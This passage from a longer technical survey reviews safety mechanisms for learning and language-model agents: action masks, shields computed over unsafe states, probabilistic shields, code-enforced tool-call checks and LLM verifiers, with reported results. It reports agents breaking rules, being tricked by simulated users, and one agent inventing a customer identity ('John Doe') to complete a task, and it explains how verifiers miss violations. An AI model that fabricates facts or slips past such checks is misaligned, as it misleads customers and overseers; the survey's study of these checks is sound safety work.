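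These designs were tested in a maze with a locked door and a key hidden in a box, on a robot arm that picks up a block, and on taxi trips through a real street network in New York. In the taxi test, the policy learned only to drive, so it couldn't complete a trip without the rules.

| Design | Maze solved | Training steps to master the arm | New taxi trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88.8% | about 250,000 | not possible |
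| Verifier | 90.0% | about 250,000 | 70.8% |
| Enforcer | 98.2% | about 100,000 | 68.4% |
| Learner | 93.8% | about 100,000 | 64.0% |

The verifier's gain in the maze was small compared with the variation in its results, about 8 percentage points either way. The verifier can correct a trained policy's choices but can't take the agent to places the policy never learned to reach. The enforcer did best in the maze because its policy only had to learn how to move. In the taxi test, the learner came last even with six times as much training.

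The enforcer and the learner are about equally fast on the robot arm, so a designer who looked only at performance there might choose either. But the learner's network only approximates the rules, and nothing stops it from closing the gripper on empty air. Oswald and colleagues measured success and speed but didn't report how often this happened.

Taking every action as soon as it is valid is risky outside a maze. If the file-management program worked this way, it would delete every file it had permission to delete. Oswald and colleagues avoid such problems by adding intermediate goals to the preconditions, so that the arm closes its gripper only after it has reached the block. Their preconditions therefore depend partly on whether an action is useful, not just on whether it is possible.

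### Looking ahead with a shield

A shield checks whether an action could lead to a violation of a safety rule later on. Designers usually write the rule in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "The agent is never on the staircase" becomes

always (not on staircase)

A rule can also be about the order of events, such as "the agent must not open the door until the alarm is off". The designer then adds a fact to the model that becomes true if the agent opens the door too early. Every such rule therefore amounts to keeping the agent out of a set of unsafe states.

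Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describe the computation as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation from there whatever the agent does. To find these states, the program works backwards from the set U of unsafe ones:

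D₀ = U

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : every action available in s has a possible outcome in Dᵢ}

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing new to the set. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are outside the final set.

Suppose a corridor has four cells in a row, with a staircase after cell 4. The agent can step left or right, and the floor slopes down towards the stairs:

| Cell | Step left | Step right |
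|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible (wall) | cell 2 |
| 2 | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 3 | cell 2, or cell 4 if the floor is wet | cell 4 |
| 4 | staircase | staircase |

The slope in cell 4 is so steep that the agent slides onto the stairs whatever it does. The computation goes as follows:

1. The staircase is unsafe.
2. Cell 4 is dangerous, because both steps end on the staircase.
3. Cell 3 is dangerous, because a step right leads to cell 4 and a step left may do so too.
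4. Cell 2 is not dangerous, because a step left always leads to cell 1. Nothing new has joined the set, so the program stops.

For an agent that starts in cell 1 or 2, the shield blocks only one action, which is stepping right in cell 2. A precondition check would allow this step because cell 3 is next to cell 2 with no wall between them. A filter that only forbade steps straight onto the staircase would not help here, because it would first intervene in cell 4, where it would have to forbid both steps and the agent would slide down anyway.

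The safe cells, 1 and 2, form an invariant like the ones in the unsolvability certificates. The agent has a permitted action in each cell, and no permitted action takes it outside these two cells. This makes a finished shield easy to check, at least when the model is small enough to check every state.

If the model didn't include the wet floor, cell 3 would count as safe, because a step left would always lead back to cell 2. The shield would let the agent enter cell 3, and the agent could slide down the stairs once somebody had mopped the floor. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to the model. A shield also can't ensure that a camera recognises the staircase.

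### How much risk to allow

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent can be too strict. It closes off cell 3 completely even if the floor is wet only once in a million steps. A probabilistic shield takes into account how likely each outcome is. It permits an action if the agent could afterwards keep the risk of a violation within a given number of steps at or below a threshold ε.

Suppose the floor is wet on one step in ten. An agent that enters cell 3 and steps straight back has a 10% chance of ending up on the stairs, so a shield with ε = 0.1 lets it in. But the shield makes the same calculation afresh on every visit. Over ten visits, the chance of at least one fall is

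1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Könighofer and colleagues describe this problem with a similar example. A shield could instead keep count of the risks the agent has already taken, but it would be harder to compute and would hold past risks against an agent that had come through them unharmed. They prefer the version without a memory. That is a reasonable choice for a short mission, but anyone who reads "ε = 0.1" as a limit on the total risk will be badly misled.

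They tested both kinds of shield on simulated delivery drones. In one test, a second drone tried to collide with the learning agent's drone. The shielded agent had no collisions during training and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The agent without a shield eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions. In the other test, each cell had a 5% chance of wind pushing the drone off course, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead:

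| Shield | Route the agent learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | the shortest, close to the buildings | most collisions |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | fastest learning and highest reward |
| ε = 0 | all the way round | fewest collisions, lower final reward |

The agent learned better when it was permitted a little risk than at either extreme. In both tests the shield used the correct model of the simulator, so the results show what a shield can do when its model is right.

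A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, as an action mask does. It can also act after the choice, by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. The learning program must then credit the reward to the replacement action. Otherwise, an agent in cell 2 that chooses "right" but is made to step left will learn the wrong value for "right".

Computing a shield takes time proportional to the size of the model. The best methods handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The model can be made smaller by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, including the agent's goal. The drone's shield doesn't depend on the delivery address, so the same shield works for every delivery in the area.

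A shield can keep an agent's goal reachable, for example by stopping a drone from draining its battery too far from its destination. Like a precondition check, though, it doesn't make the agent reach the goal. Whether the agent does so still depends on its policy.

### Rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually act by calling tools, such as "cancel ticket" in an airline's booking system. Many developers write safety rules into the model's instructions and hope it follows them. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of these rules ordinary code could enforce instead.

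They began with 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of such agents, and found that 85% had no rules to enforce. In 49, the agent got no safety instructions, and in another 19 it got only general aims, such as maintaining "discretion and security". Only five had concrete rules for the agent, such as a ban on cancelling a booking after the passenger has flown part of it.

Hong and colleagues then went through three sets of concrete rules sentence by sentence:

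| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The 74% comes from a small and partly artificial sample. A language model wrote the medical rules, because no suitable benchmark had any.

About two thirds of the enforceable requirements needed only a simple check when the agent calls a tool. For example, before cancelling a ticket, the tool checks that it belongs to the customer. This is a precondition, like "agent has key". Only five requirements, all medical, needed a rule about the order of actions or a way to track where information goes. The unenforceable ones concerned matters such as tone, invented information and judgement. For example, code can't reliably tell whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. It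 can block compensation until the customer uses the word "compensation", but that is a slightly different, more precise rule.

In the experiment, the agents had the rules in their instructions both with and without the checks:

| Tasks and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
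| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, no run broke any of these rules, which the design guarantees because the tool rejects any call that would break one. When simulated users tried to trick the medical assistant, 62% of runs without the checks broke a rule, compared with none of the runs with them.

More surprisingly, the agents completed more tasks. The increases in the airline tasks could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that tries something forbidden learns which rule it would have broken and can try another way. Without the check, it carries on to a wrong result. Newer models probably break fewer rules than these did, but the checks add so little overhead that this is a weak reason to leave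 them out.

An agent with zero violations may still have taken illegitimate actions, because a correct rule can rely on a false fact. In the ticket check, for example, the agent supplies the customer's ID. An agent that copied the owner's ID from the booking would pass, whoever the customer was, unless another rule required the customer to log in first.

Somebody also has to write the checks, and translating rules from natural language is unreliable, as the experiments with PDDL showed. In some cases a program can get the checks from the computer. In *Look Before You Leap*, a 2026 paper on checking agents' actions in advance, the checker confirms before a file search that the search program is installed, the command is well formed and the installed version accepts every option. It sometimes refuses a command that would have worked, but the agent can recover.

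### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action is of limited use if the agent can't find a good one. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential finding in their review of safety for language-model agents. It comes from a single study, and they say it needs replication.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave two fairly small models customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one design, the model called tools directly. In another, the same model also planned the next step and acted as a verifier that compared each proposed action with the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in a row its last proposal went through anyway.

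A success counted as safe if the agent completed the task without breaking any rule. The table gives percentages of all tasks:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
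| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier caught 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule, yet almost every completed task still included a violation. One reason is that the chance of a miss grows with the number of attempts. If an agent makes ten forbidden proposals in one task, the chance that at least one gets through is about 46%, assuming misses are independent.

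Most of the violations in the shop involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this and the agent completed the task. The verifier would probably not have stopped it, because it had instructions to approve every search for a customer's identity. Sah and colleagues suggest a symbolic check that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained from an earlier tool call, but they didn't test it.

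Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, and total completion fell clearly in only one of the table's four cases. The table therefore doesn't support what the name "verifier tax" suggests, that the verifier made the agents worse at their tasks. The agents did struggle after a rejection, failing to find an acceptable alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. The measurable drawback was greater computation, as the design with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though some of these went on the extra planning step.

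Hong and colleagues' agents also did airline tasks, and GPT-5 completed 70% of them without breaking an enforced rule. The two studies differ in several ways, and we can't tell which mattered most. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, the checks were code instead of another prompt, and Sah and colleagues also counted invented identifiers as violations. But together the studies suggest that blocking works well when the check is reliable and the agent is capable enough to use the error message.

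*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) uses a learned model to judge from the screen whether an action should run now, and blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the check stricter, so it lets fewer bad actions through but blocks more good ones. Unless the model separates good actions from bad ones perfectly, no threshold avoids both errors, so this kind of check reduces risk without giving a guarantee.

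### Needs, guarantees and costs

All the guarantees in this table assume that the rules and the facts are correct:

| Method | Needs | Guarantees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | preconditions and effects; facts at the start | every action is valid and the plan reaches the goal | a search for each new problem, which may run out of time |
| Action mask | preconditions; facts before every action | every action is valid | training; the agent may never reach the goal |
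| Mask with learned grounding | preconditions; feedback on broken rules | nothing | violations while it learns, and a few afterwards |
| Shield | a model of the agent and its surroundings; a safety rule; the current state | the agent never breaks the rule | heavy computation for large models; may block useful routes |
| Probabilistic shield | the same, with probabilities | after each action, the agent can still keep the risk below the threshold | risks can add up over repeated actions |
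| Symbolic guardrails | concrete rules that code can check | no tool call breaks an encoded rule | writing the rules; no protection where they need judgement |
| Language model as verifier | rules in ordinary language | nothing | missed violations; about two to three times the tokens in Sah and colleagues' tests |

A planner can use a shield too, because the shield's computation doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose the goal is to fetch something from cell 3 of the corridor, and the planner's action model leaves out the wet floor. The planner will return a valid plan to go in and come back. A shield built from the fuller model will stop the agent in cell 2, and the planner will have to report that it can't complete the task safely.
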